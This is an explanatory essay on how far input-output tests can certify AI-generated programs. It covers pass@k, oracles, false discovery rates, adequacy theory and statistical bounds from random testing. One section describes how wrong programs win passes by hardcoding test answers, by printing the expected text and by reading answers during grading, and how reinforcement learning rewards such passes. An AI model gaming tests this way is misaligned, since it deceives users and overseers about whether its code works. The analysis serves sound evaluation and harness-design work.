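# Can a small set of input-output tests show that a generated program is correct?

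## What a test can say about a program

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the expected ones. This is the usual way to judge a program written by an AI system. A language model, trained on large amounts of text and code, receives a description of a task and writes a function. Another program, called a test harness, then runs the function on a handful of inputs. If every output matches the expected one, the function counts as correct, although it may still give wrong outputs on inputs that were not tested.

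A function can pass every test in a small set and still be wrong, as a problem from geometry shows. The task is to write a function that returns the greatest number of regions that can be made inside a circle by placing n points on it and joining every pair with a straight line. For one to five points the answers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and anyone who notices the doubling might write a function that returns 2^(n−1). That function passes all five tests, but at six points it returns 32 when the correct answer is 31. The error then grows quickly. At ten points the function returns 512 instead of 256, and at twenty it returns 524,288 instead of 5,036. *Maximal number of regions obtained by joining n points around a circle*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), includes a warning about the doubling and a correct Python program that also fits on one line.

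The two functions agree up to n = 5 because the true answer is the sum of the first five entries in a row of Pascal's triangle, and the whole row adds up to 2^(n−1). Up to n = 5 the row has at most five entries, so the two sums are equal. At n = 6 the row is 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, and the true answer leaves off the last 1. Tests on the first five inputs therefore cannot distinguish the right program from the wrong one. Five terms would be enough to determine the answer for someone who already knew that it was a polynomial in n of degree four or less, but the tests alone don't establish that.

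### From a task to a verdict

Much current practice follows *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each problem has a function header, a description in words and a few tests, 7.7 on average. Before then, researchers had mostly scored generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution, which works badly because two correct programs can look completely different. Chen and colleagues instead ran each program and counted it as correct if it passed the tests. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), which covers code generation in several programming languages, still scores programs by the HumanEval protocol.

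The score is usually called pass@k. It is the chance that at least one of k programs drawn from the model for a problem passes that problem's tests, averaged over all problems. To estimate it, researchers draw n programs per problem (n at least k), count the c that pass, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For k = 1, the estimate is c/n.

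A specification states, formally or in words, what a program must do on every allowed input, such as "return the greatest number of regions for n points". A test case is an input paired with the output that a correct program must give, such as input 6 and output 31. For large systems this is a simplification, since the *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, the IEEE Computer Society's guide to software engineering, also includes timing and the state of the system in a test case. A test suite is the set of test cases used to judge a program, and a program passes the suite only if it passes every case.

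The specification covers every allowed input, of which the suite tests only a few. Testing them all is rarely feasible. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, and a machine that ran a billion of them per second would need more than 580 years. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basic syllabus of an international certification body for testers, includes the principles that exhaustive testing is infeasible except in trivial cases and that passing every test cannot prove a program correct. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the second point in 1970, when he said that testing can be used to show that bugs are present, "but never to show their absence", a line quoted in the *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*.

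A test also needs a source of expected outputs, called an oracle. The oracle can be a table of known values, a trusted reference program or a person. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the person as the last resort when no automatic source will do. It also defines an ideal oracle, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer but is unavailable except in the most trivial cases, so testers use substitutes. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), the paper on DeepMind's contest-programming system, describes using agreement between programs as the oracle. To make extra tests for contest problems, the team altered existing inputs, ran 30 accepted solutions on each new one, and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output.

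A test suite can err in two ways. One is a false positive, where a wrong program passes. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) gives an example from a problem about removing adjacent pairs of numbers from a list to collect the largest total difference. Two programs passed the whole benchmark suite, so the benchmark labelled both correct. On a new list of seven numbers, one returned the correct answer, 159, and the other returned 167. The oracle was correct here. A wrong program can pass even when every expected output is right, because the suite may include none of the inputs on which the program fails.

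A false negative is a correct program that the suite rejects. The cause is usually a fault in the oracle or the specification. If six points are equally spaced around the circle, three of the lines meet at the centre and the count is 30, one less than the maximum. A test author who overlooked the word "greatest" could put 30 in the suite as the expected answer, and every correct program would fail. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in real benchmarks. The wording may not specify which inputs are allowed or how the function should handle errors, so a capable model loses marks for a reasonable interpretation.

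(Readers who come from software testing should beware. In that trade the "positive" is the discovery of a defect, so the ISTQB glossary entry at imbus' *false negative result* describes a test that misses a real defect, which is a false positive in the sense used here.)

### Two rates that share a name

Two percentages describe how often wrong programs pass, and mixing them up leads to serious mistakes. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong programs that pass, while the false discovery rate is the share of passing programs that are wrong.

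The share of passing programs that are wrong depends on how many programs were correct to begin with, as well as on the test suite. Suppose a suite passes every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. If 200 of 1,000 programs are correct, 40 of the 800 wrong ones also pass, so 17% of the 240 passing programs are wrong. If only 20 are correct, 49 of the 980 wrong ones pass the same suite, and 71% of the 69 passing programs are wrong.

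| Correct programs | Wrong programs | Wrong ones that pass (5%) | All that pass | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 10 | 810 | 1% |
| 200 | 800 | 40 | 240 | 17% |
| 20 | 980 | 49 | 69 | 71% |

If a share p of the programs is correct and the false-positive rate is f, the false discovery rate is (1−p)f / (p + (1−p)f). This rate rises slightly if the suite also rejects some correct programs. If it rejected 2 of the 20 correct programs, 73% of the passes would be wrong. To keep the false discovery rate at 5%, the suite could pass about 1.3% of wrong programs when 200 in 1,000 are correct, but only about 0.1% when 20 are. A pass is therefore the weakest evidence of correctness on hard problems and from weak models, because fewer of those programs are correct.

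The same arithmetic is simpler in odds. When every correct program passes, a pass multiplies the odds that the program is correct by 1/f. With f at 5% the factor is 20, so odds of 1 to 4 become 5 to 1, and odds of 1 to 49 become 20 to 49. Silva and Perera (2026), in *BACE*, base a code-generation method on this idea. They treat each test result as noisy evidence, and they call a wrong program's success on a valid test an "accidental pass". Most of their tests come from a language model and may be wrong, so a pass changes the odds less when the test is doubtful. They take the examples printed in the problem statement as reliable, so they rule out any program that fails one.

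Two tests that each give a factor of 20 give a combined factor of 400 only if the second passes just 5% of the wrong programs that survived the first. Tests often catch the same wrong programs, however, and miss the same ones. In the circle problem, a function that returns 2^(n−1) passes at both n = 4 and n = 5, so those two tests don't rule it out.

Two papers use the term "false-positive rate" for different quantities. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) uses it in the sense given above, with the truly incorrect programs as the denominator. The AlphaCode paper uses it for a false discovery rate. The AlphaCode team picked problems that its model had apparently solved, read one passing solution for each, and recorded how many were wrong. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing what share of all the programs was correct. For example, Ray's main set of code samples contains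 only wrong programs, so its false discovery rate is 100% if any program passes, whatever the false-positive rate is.

The false-positive rate is useful for comparing two test suites on the same programs. For a program that has just passed, the more useful figure is the false discovery rate, or one minus that rate, which is the probability that the program is correct given that it passed. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines this probability for a cheap model that retries until something passes, and compares it with a stronger model's single-attempt accuracy.

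Measuring either rate also requires knowing which programs are correct, and experiments usually use a larger test suite to decide this. The resampling paper explicitly assumes that a program is correct if it passes the larger suite. Ray calls the stricter checker a proxy and warns that a measured rate of zero means zero on the cases tried. Wrong programs that also pass the larger suite are counted as correct, which tends to make the measured rates too low.

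### What people do with a pass, and how wrong programs get one

Wrong programs that pass the tests inflate benchmark scores, especially pass@k when k is large. Suppose a model never writes a correct program, but each of its programs has an independent 5% chance of passing. Its pass@1 would be 5%, and its pass@100 would be over 99%.

Tests are also used to decide whether to accept code. Chen and colleagues point out that software teams usually integrate new code only if it passes tests, and they suggest that this is perhaps the best reason to grade models the same way. The person accepting the code sees only programs that passed, and a good benchmark average doesn't help them if the function they accept is wrong. The risk that matters to them is therefore the false discovery rate, the share of passing programs that are incorrect.

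In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes programs, an automatic checker such as a test suite scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like those that scored well. A false positive therefore distorts the measurement and also rewards the model for a mistake, which it will tend to repeat. As Ray notes, repeated reward is enough to cause this, even if the model never sees the tests.

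Wrong programs reach a pass by three routes, and it pays to keep them apart because they call for different remedies.

Some incorrect programs pass by luck. Each is a real attempt at the task, but it contains a mistake that the tests happen not to expose. Liu and colleagues give a real example from HumanEval, where the task was to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and finally converted the result to a set, a Python type that doesn't guarantee any order. Python often lists a small set of small whole numbers in ascending order anyway, and the program passed every test. More tests help catch this kind of error if they differ from the existing ones.

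Some incorrect programs pass because they fit the tests. A function for the circle problem could store the answers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and return zero for everything else. The program's author can extend such a table to cover any test they can see, so exposing it requires held-out tests, which neither the author nor the training process has seen. If a problem calls for yes or no and every test expects yes, a program that always prints "YES" will also pass. The AlphaCode team guarded against this in its evaluation sets by dropping any problem whose tests did not include at least two different outputs.

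The remaining way for an incorrect program to pass is to interfere with the grading. Ray's examples include a function that returns the wrong value but prints the expected text, which the checker accepts as an answer. The program would pass even with excellent inputs and correct expected outputs, because its return value doesn't affect the result. More tests of the same kind would not help, and neither would held-out tests if the program can find the expected answer while it runs. To prevent this, the harness must compare the value the function actually returned and keep both the answers and the comparison out of the program's reach. An ordinary sandbox does not guarantee that. Chen and colleagues built theirs to stop generated code from damaging the host machine or sending out its data, but a program can tamper with its own grade without harming the host.

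## When finitely many tests settle the matter

Even if the harness is sound and every expected output is right, a finite suite cannot certify an arbitrary program. Any correct program can be altered to return a wrong answer for a single input that the suite leaves out, and the altered program will still pass every test. For the circle problem, the added line could be "if n is 1,000, return 0", and a tester who tried every n from 1 to 999 would not detect the error.

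In *Skeleton Coding*, Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2026) calculate how many tests it takes to rule out every such exception in a small example. The inputs are strings of d bits, and the right answer is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The 2^d candidates are the correct program and, for each string except the all-zeros string, a program that is wrong only on that string. Each test removes at most one candidate, so ruling out all the wrong ones takes 2^d − 1 tests. If the inputs have ten bits and all candidates are equally likely at the start, a program that has passed 1,000 of the 1,023 useful tests has only a 1 in 24 chance of being correct.

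*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) recalls John Rushby's 1992 argument that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because physical behaviour is continuous, but software can behave quite differently on neighbouring inputs. Böhme answers that typical programs do not resemble the textbook counterexample with a branch that almost never runs. That may well be true, and it matters for anyone who estimates a failure rate from random tests. But it is an empirical claim about the programs people usually write, so it can't make passing the tests a proof of correctness. A program can also pass the tests and be wrong without having such a branch. The function 2^(n−1) has none, and it is wrong at every n from six upwards.

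### When would a pass be a proof?

Goodenough and Gerhart's *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) gave the first well-known answer. It concerns test criteria, which are rules for what counts as a thorough test, such as "use five different inputs" or "run every line at least once". A criterion is *reliable* for a program if the program either passes all the test sets that satisfy the criterion or fails all of them. It is *valid* if, whenever the program is wrong on some input, it fails at least one test set that satisfies the criterion.

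If a program passes one test set that satisfies a reliable and valid criterion, the program is correct. If it were wrong somewhere, then by validity it would fail some test set that satisfies the criterion. By reliability, it would then fail all such sets, including the one it passed.

The function 2^(n−1) shows how a rule for choosing tests can lack either property. The rule "use five different inputs" is valid for this function, because a tester can include an input where the function fails. It isn't reliable, because the function passes on 1 to 5 and fails on 6 to 10. Under the rule "use only inputs from 1 to 5", the function always passes, so the rule is reliable but not valid.

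Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, report an objection that Weyuker and Ostrand raised in 1980: for any given program, every criterion is reliable, valid or both. If a criterion is not valid, the program has an error that no test set satisfying the criterion exposes, so the program passes every such set, which makes the criterion reliable. A correct program passes every test, so every criterion is both reliable and valid for it. So once a program has passed, showing that the criterion is both reliable and valid amounts to showing that the program is correct. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, accordingly treats testing as a special kind of proving, with a mechanical part (running the cases) and a mathematical part (justifying the criterion).

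The hard part is mathematical. Goodenough and Gerhart had shown by example that running every statement or every path is usually not enough. *Program Testing Complexity and Test Criteria* (1980) found that this was true even for very restrictive classes of programs. William Howden had ruled out a general solution in 1976. Zhu and colleagues summarize his result as showing that no computable criterion satisfies both requirements.

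For any single program, there is a finite test set on which a pass would imply correctness. If the program is wrong, one input on which it fails is enough, and if it is right, any set works. But no procedure can find such a set for every program. Suppose one could. Take any program M, and write a function f that takes a number n, runs M for n steps, and returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. Let the specification require 0 for every n, so that f meets it exactly when M runs forever. The procedure would supply a finite list of inputs for f, and running f on them would show whether M ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every M.

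### Bringing in the alternatives

Researchers made progress by considering a restricted set of programs instead of all possible ones. *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning* (Bergadano and Gunetti) restates two notions of correctness that Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin studied in 1982. In the first, the tester compares the program with a known correct program, and a test set is *reliable* if agreement on the tests implies agreement everywhere. In the second, the tester has only a set of alternative programs, at least one of which is correct. A test set is then *adequate* for a program P if every alternative that matches P on the tests matches it on all inputs. If P also gives the right outputs on an adequate test set, P is correct, because the correct alternative matches it on the tests and therefore everywhere.

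A computer can build an adequate test set if there are finitely many alternatives to P and it can decide whether any two of these programs are equivalent. Bergadano and Gunetti start with no tests and look for an alternative that agrees with P on all the tests so far. If the alternative differs from P on some input, they add that input to the tests. If it is equivalent to P, they discard it. Each round eliminates at least one alternative, so the process ends.

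The number of tests needed depends on which alternative programs are possible. Martin (1976), in *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification*, proved that if two programs both belong to a known finite set, finitely many test points can establish whether they are equivalent, and that the expected number of points is at most the logarithm of the set's size. Because this bound is on an average, some sets can need far more tests, as in the bit-string example above, where 2^d candidates require 2^d − 1 tests.

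In 1983, Elaine Weyuker defined test adequacy in terms of program inference. In her account, which Bergadano and Gunetti restate, a tester records the program's outputs on the test inputs and gives these examples to a procedure that infers a program from them. The test set is adequate if the inferred program, the tested program and the specification all agree on every input. Suppose the tested program computes 2^(n−1), the inputs are 1 to 5, and the procedure is biased toward doubling. It will infer 2^(n−1), which matches the program but not the specification. A procedure that fits polynomials would infer a different program from the same five outputs. So Weyuker's definition, too, is of little use until someone states which programs the procedure may return.

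Being able to learn a program from examples is also weaker than being able to certify it. Suppose the possible functions are the one that is 0 everywhere and all those that are 1 at a single whole number and 0 elsewhere. A learner who guesses "0 everywhere" until a 1 turns up will settle on the right function in every case. But no finite test set is adequate for the zero function, because a 1 could still turn up at an untested input, so the learner can never announce that the search is over if no 1 appears.

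### Classes with a complete finite suite

Finitely many tests are enough for some infinite classes of functions. For example, the values at any d+1 different inputs determine a polynomial of degree at most d. If two such polynomials agree on d+1 inputs, their difference is a polynomial of degree at most d with at least d+1 roots. A nonzero polynomial of that degree has at most d roots, so the difference is zero and the two polynomials are the same.

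Linear recurrences have a similar property. In a recurrence of order k, each term is a fixed combination of the k terms before it, as in the Fibonacci numbers, where k is 2. If two sequences obey recurrences of order at most k, possibly different ones, and agree on 2k consecutive terms, they agree on every later term. The proof uses the operation E, which moves a sequence along by one place. For example, a sequence a that doubles at each step satisfies (E − 2)a = 0. Any recurrence of order k can likewise be written as a polynomial in E of degree k that turns the sequence into zeros. The product of the two sequences' polynomials has degree at most 2k and turns both sequences into zeros, so it also turns their difference into zeros. The difference therefore obeys a recurrence of order at most 2k, and if 2k consecutive terms of it are zero, every later term is zero too.

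A comparator network sorts a list of n numbers by comparing pairs of positions in a fixed sequence that doesn't depend on the data, swapping the two numbers if they are in the wrong order. Such a network sorts every list if it sorts all 2^n lists of zeros and ones. Suppose it fails on some list, leaving a larger number v just before a smaller one. Replace every number in the original list by 1 if it is at least v and by 0 otherwise. This replacement keeps the order of any two numbers or makes them equal, so after each comparison, every position holds the 0 or 1 that replaced the number it would have held. The output therefore has a 1 just before a 0, which means the network also fails on a list of zeros and ones.

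If a comparator network with ten positions correctly sorts all 1,024 lists of ten zeros and ones, it sorts every list of ten numbers, so 1,024 tests replace infinitely many. This guarantee applies only to comparator networks. An ordinary function could count the zeros in its input, return that many zeros and fill the rest with ones. It would pass all 1,024 tests but give the wrong output for every list of ten numbers greater than 1.

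Programs with memory must be tested with sequences of inputs. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) covers designs in which the current state and the next input together determine the output and the next state. The design has n states, and the tester assumes that the correct version has at most m, where m is at least n. The method, now known as the W-method, uses two sets of input sequences, P and W. The sequences in P reach every state of the design and take every transition out of it. For any two states, some sequence in W produces different outputs. If m equals n, the tests consist of each sequence in P followed by each sequence in W. If m is larger, the tester also inserts every possible sequence of up to m − n inputs between the two parts.

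If the design and the correct version respond identically to all these sequences, they respond identically to every sequence. The P part brings the two machines to a pair of states that should correspond, and the rest checks that they do. Because P also includes every transition, the correspondence holds after each step, so the two machines are the same apart from the names of their states. The bound m matters because a machine needs states to keep track of past inputs. With enough extra states, it could pass every test in the suite and fail one input later.

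Chow tried the method with pencil and paper on three real designs. A process-control module with five states and four inputs needed 48 sequences, which exposed a subtle error that a suite covering every branch could miss. A graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs needed about 400. For all three, Chow assumed that the correct version had as many states as the design. Each extra state multiplies the longest batch of sequences by the number of inputs, so allowing two more for the graphics language would require on the order of 100,000 sequences. Chow also acknowledges that m is a human guess, because the tester doesn't have the correct design and usually has to estimate its number of states from the design under test.

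Le Métayer, Nicolas and Ridoux (2000), in *Verification by Testing for Recursive Program Schemes*, showed how to determine the bound from the program text. They arrange functions on the whole numbers in levels. Level 1 contains the constants and the functions that add a constant. A function at level i+1 starts from some value at 0 and gets each later value by applying a level-i function to the one before. For level i, the inputs 0 to i form a complete suite, because every function at that level either settles into a short cycle or keeps growing, and two different growing functions can agree on at most i−1 inputs.

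The paper's example is a program that reverses a list, and the property to check is that the result always has the same length as the input. Replacing each list by its length gives a function at level 3, so tests on four lists, of lengths 0, 1, 2 and 3, prove the property for lists of every length. The tests don't prove that the program reverses anything, since a program that returned its input unchanged would also pass.

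### The circle problem with a class assumed

The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 can now have a certificate, or rather two that contradict each other. Assume first that the answer is a polynomial in n of degree at most 4. Five terms fix it, and repeated subtraction finds it. The differences between neighbouring terms are 1, 2, 4, 8, the differences of those are 1, 2, 4, then 1, 2, and finally 1. For a polynomial of degree at most 4, this last row is constant. Writing another 1 in it and adding back up gives 3, 7, 15 and then 31. The formula is

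(n^4 − 6n^3 + 23n^2 − 18n + 24)/24.

Now assume a recurrence of order 1, so that each term is a fixed multiple of the one before. The first two terms show that the multiple is 2, and the other three fit this, so the formula is 2^(n−1) and the next term is 32.

| Class assumed | Terms that are always enough | Sixth term, given the first five |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, degree at most 4 | 5 | 31 |
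| Recurrence, order at most 1 | 2 | 32 |
| Polynomial, degree at most 5 | 6 | not determined |
| Recurrence, order at most 5 | 10 | not determined |

If polynomials of degree 5 are allowed, the first five terms no longer determine the polynomial. Adding a multiple of (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) leaves those terms unchanged but can give the sixth any value. The last class in the table contains both candidates, because every polynomial of degree 4 obeys a recurrence of order 5. The difference between the two sequences obeys a recurrence of order 6, so they could agree on at most five terms in a row, and they agree on exactly five.

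The five terms are the same throughout the table. The certificate comes from the tests together with a bound on the class, and somebody has to justify the bound. Here geometry does it. Drawing a line adds one region, plus one more for each line that it crosses inside the circle. There is a line for every two points and, when the count is greatest, a separate crossing for every four, so the total is 1 + C(n,2) + C(n,4), which has degree 4. (That argument gives the whole answer, of course, and leaves the tests with only slips in the code to catch.)

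Both the program and the correct answer have to be in the class. A function that returns 2^(n−1) passes all five tests even when the tester knows that the answer is a polynomial of degree 4. The tester can rule it out by reading the code and seeing that it doesn't compute a polynomial.

### Is there a bound for generated code?

A language model that writes in Python can write any function that Python can express, so the task itself doesn't restrict the programs to a useful class. A length limit is always available because every generated program is finite, and by Martin's result a finite set of programs has a finite suite. But such a limit is useless in practice, because an exception such as "if n is 7,391,482, return 0" takes only a few dozen characters. If the limit leaves room for a correct program plus an exception at any number of up to 100 digits, the suite must include every such number.

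A person can instead write part of the program. In program sketching, which Golatkar and colleagues name as a forerunner of their method, a programmer writes an incomplete program and a synthesizer fills the gaps. If each gap can be filled in only finitely many ways, the class is finite and may be small enough to handle. Golatkar and colleagues' own proposal constrains the program less. The user writes a skeleton, which gives the data types, the modules and each function's name, inputs and outputs, often with a statement of what the function must guarantee, and the model writes the function bodies.

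Their theory measures how much the number of tests needed depends on the structure. In the earlier task of telling whether a string of d bits has an odd number of ones, the structure that allowed one exception needed 2^d − 1 tests. Another structure also allows 2^d programs, but each program can only choose some of the d positions and report whether the number of ones there is odd. For this structure, d tests are enough. Each test is a string with a single 1 in a different position, and it shows whether the program counts that position.

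With ten bits, those ten tests guarantee a correct program under the second structure. Under the first, they leave 1,014 candidates, only one of which is correct. Suppose the user doesn't know which structure the model picked and gives each an even chance. After a pass, the odds are 1,014 to 1 that the model picked the first structure, because the tests removed so few of its programs. The probability that the program is correct is 2 in 1,015. A suite designed for the structure the user has in mind may therefore prove almost nothing about the program the model wrote.

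A skeleton can also make it possible to test a program's parts separately. Golatkar and colleagues consider a chain of n small functions, each of which takes one input bit and one bit from the function before it. Testing every function separately takes 4n tests. Testing only the final output can take 2^n, because a later function may hide an earlier mistake. For 20 functions, that is 80 tests against more than a million. This is the worst case, though. If no function ever discards the bit it receives from the previous one, n+1 tests of the final output are enough.

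A user may want a program that is easy to maintain or doesn't waste memory, and input-output tests can't check for either. Programs with the same outputs pass the same tests, so passing doesn't change their relative probabilities. If a correctly behaving program from the model has a 40% chance of also meeting the user's other requirements, then no set of input-output tests, however large, can raise the chance of getting an acceptable program above 40%.

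These results assume that the program has the structure in the skeleton and that the tests rule out candidates exactly as probability theory prescribes. Prompting a model guarantees neither, as Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge, so something has to check the finished code against the skeleton. A bigger gap between the theory and ordinary use is that the real skeletons in their experiments still allowed the model to write any code inside each function, including a special case for a single input. The class of possible programs is therefore not small, and no test suite is complete for it.

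The experiments are consistent with this. On 20 tasks from ProgramBench, a benchmark in which a model rebuilds an existing program and may run the original on any input, models passed 61.5% of the hidden tests. Giving them more of the benchmark's tests helped, but the average pass rate stayed below 100% however many they were given. In a separate comparison on the same tests, a skeleton with a contract for each function raised the mean pass rate from 64.0% to 70.9%, and adding rules that span several functions raised it to 73.7%. These gains may overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the skeletons came from the correct program's source code, which somebody asking for new software would not have.

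## What passing random tests allows one to conclude

No finite set of tests can prove an arbitrary program correct, but tests on randomly drawn inputs can be used to bound how often it fails. The failure probability, ε, is the chance that the program gives a wrong output on an input drawn from a stated distribution. The natural distribution is the mix of inputs that users will supply. If one call in a million asks for n = 1,000, a circle program that is wrong only for that input has a failure probability of one in a million, which would be good enough for many purposes.

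### From n passes to a bound

A program that fails on a random input with probability ε passes n independently drawn tests with probability (1 − ε)^n. For example, a program that fails on 30% of inputs passes ten tests with probability 0.7^10, or about 2.8%.

To get an upper bound on the failure probability, the tester finds the value ε at which a program would pass all n tests 5% of the time. Setting (1 − ε)^n = 0.05 gives ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Any program that fails more often than this had less than a 5% chance of passing, so the tester rules it out "at 95% confidence". When ε is small, (1 − ε)^n is close to e^(−εn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

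| Random tests passed, none failed | Failure probability still allowed at 95% confidence | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 billion | one in a billion | one in a billion |

A HumanEval problem has about eight tests. Even if they were random draws, a program that passed all eight could still have a failure probability as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Higher confidence requires more tests, and at 99% the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6. McKenney (2017), in *Is Parallel Programming Hard*, applies the same formula to bugs that appear only in some runs, and finds that ruling out a 10% failure rate at 99% confidence takes 44 runs without a failure.

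The last row of the table is a standard that engineers have set for aircraft and other life-critical systems. Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to show that a system meets this standard in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They grant that software doesn't wear out and that a program is simply right or wrong, so the randomness comes from the stream of inputs. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission has an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see one failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini, reached a similar conclusion the same year. Other evidence, such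 as a record of good engineering practice, raises the reliability that can be demonstrated, but not by nearly enough to meet the standard.

Those waiting times are for systems that handle many inputs per second in real time. For a program that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test, Butler and Finelli calculate that testing to the same standard would take 16 days. Many generated functions are also quick to test. At a microsecond per run, three billion runs take 50 minutes. The obstacle is then getting three billion correct answers from the oracle.

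### What the 95% refers to

The 95% means that a program whose failure probability is above the bound would fail the suite at least 95% of the time. The probability that a program which has passed is below the bound also depends on how likely it was to be below the bound before testing, so that probability may not be 95%. In *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992) therefore gave formulas that combine the test results with the input distribution and with prior assumptions about the failure probability.

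One simple prior treats every failure probability ε between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n passes, the mean of ε is then 1/(n+2), or 8.3% after ten passes. But this prior assigns zero probability to a perfect program, because ε = 0 is a single point in a continuous range.

Suppose instead that 20% of a model's programs are correct. If each incorrect program fails on 30% of inputs, a program that passes ten random tests has a 90% chance of being correct. If each incorrect program fails on only 1% of inputs, that chance is 22%, barely above the initial 20%. Passing ten random tests is therefore good evidence against frequent errors but almost none against rare ones.

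Passing more random tests raises the guaranteed chance that a program is perfect, but only up to a limit set by the prior. Suppose a tester initially believes there is a 20% chance that the program is perfect and a 10% chance that it is wrong but fails on fewer than one input in a million. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) derives the worst case consistent with such beliefs. However many tests the program passes, the guaranteed chance that it is perfect stays below 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or two thirds, because a wrong program might fail too rarely for the tests to detect. With more passes, though, the chance that the program completes a fixed number of further runs without failing approaches 1, which may be all a user needs.

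### How generated code breaks the assumptions

The formula (1 − ε)^n assumes that the test inputs are drawn independently from the distribution of inputs the program will receive in use. Test authors rarely choose inputs at random, and instead write small cases whose answers they can work out. For a number sequence, they usually take the first terms.

In the circle problem, the function 2^(n−1) always passes on the first five inputs. If users ask for every n from 1 to 100 equally often, it fails 95% of the time and would pass five random tests about three times in ten million. Someone who applied the table's first row to the first five terms would wrongly conclude that the function fails on at most 45% of inputs.

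The failure probability also depends on the user. The same function never fails for someone who never places more than five points on the circle. Hamlet (1985), in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, distrusted this dependence and saw it as a strength that his own theory did not sample from a "supposed" distribution of use. But without a distribution, there is no failure probability to bound, so the tester needs some other assumption about where errors lie.

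The formula also assumes that the program was fixed before the tester drew the tests. A program that stores the answers to those tests will always pass them, however often it fails on other inputs. Generated code may violate this assumption because the prompt contains some of the tests, the training data contains a whole benchmark, or the model revises its program until it passes. The problem is older than language models. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers systems that their developers have already calibrated to pass the test.

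A repaired program is a new program, so tests that the earlier version passed don't count towards its bound. Butler and Finelli examined whether one could extrapolate from the record of repairs instead. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as testers removed bugs. Even if that trend continued, it would take about 340,000 years to find the last bug that had to be removed for the program to meet the aircraft standard.

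The remaining assumption is that the oracle is correct. If it accepts a fraction a of the program's wrong outputs, tests fail at a rate of ε(1 − a), and n passes bound only that rate. If the oracle misses half the errors, the bound on ε doubles to about 6/n. If one model generates both the program and the expected outputs, with the same misinterpretation of the task in both, the oracle accepts every resulting error, so no number of passes gives a bound on ε.

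### Choosing among many candidates

A model can easily write 1,000 programs for one task. Suppose each of them fails on 30% of inputs. On average, about 28 will still pass ten random tests (1,000 × 0.7^10 ≈ 28). Ten passes would rule out a 30% failure probability at 95% confidence for a single program fixed in advance, but not for a program picked from the 1,000 because it passed.

Testing N candidates instead of one multiplies the bound by N, so the chance that at least one candidate with failure probability ε or more passes all n tests is at most N(1 − ε)^n. This holds even if the candidates tend to fail on the same inputs, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. Keeping the bound below 5% takes about ln(20N)/ε tests, where ln is the natural logarithm.

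Excluding programs that fail on 10% of inputs takes about 30 tests for one fixed program and about 99 for a choice among 1,000 (29 and 94 without the approximation). For a choice among a million, it takes about 168. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so choosing among many candidates is practical if the tester draws the tests at random after the candidates exist.

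N must count every candidate the tests could have selected, including the rejected ones. A user who sees one program and ten passes may not know that the system discarded 34 earlier attempts. If each attempt errs on 30% of inputs and faces ten fresh random tests, a system that retries until one passes them all needs about 35 attempts on average. The program it returns still errs on 30% of inputs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, warns that unit tests are imperfect checks.

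### Charging for length

Often nobody can list the candidates, because the model could have written any program. The tester can then divide the 5% risk among all possible programs before drawing the tests, so that the shares add up to no more than 5%. A program with share s gets the error-rate bound ε at which (1 − ε)^n equals s. The chance that at least one program with an error rate above its own bound passes all n tests is then at most 5%. This covers programs written after their author saw the tests, because the shares were already set.

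Length gives a convenient way to set them. If programs are strings of bits and no program is the beginning of another, the tester can give a program of k bits the share 5% × 2^(−k), and the total stays within 5%. For a program that passes n random tests, the bound is

ε ≤ (0.69k + 3)/n,

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. This is a form of the Occam bound, which goes back to work by Anselm Blumer and colleagues in 1987. The price is high. At seven bits per character, a function of 100 characters has 700 bits and needs about 4,900 passes for a bound of 10%, compared with 30 for a program fixed in advance. With ten tests the formula gives a number far above 1, which is no bound at all.

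The bound justifies suspicion of a program that is as long as the answers it reproduces. A table of stored answers grows with the test suite. If each entry takes two bits or more, k is at least 2n, so the bound stays above 1 however large n becomes. A program far shorter than the list of right answers is unlikely to have matched them by accident, even if its author saw the list.

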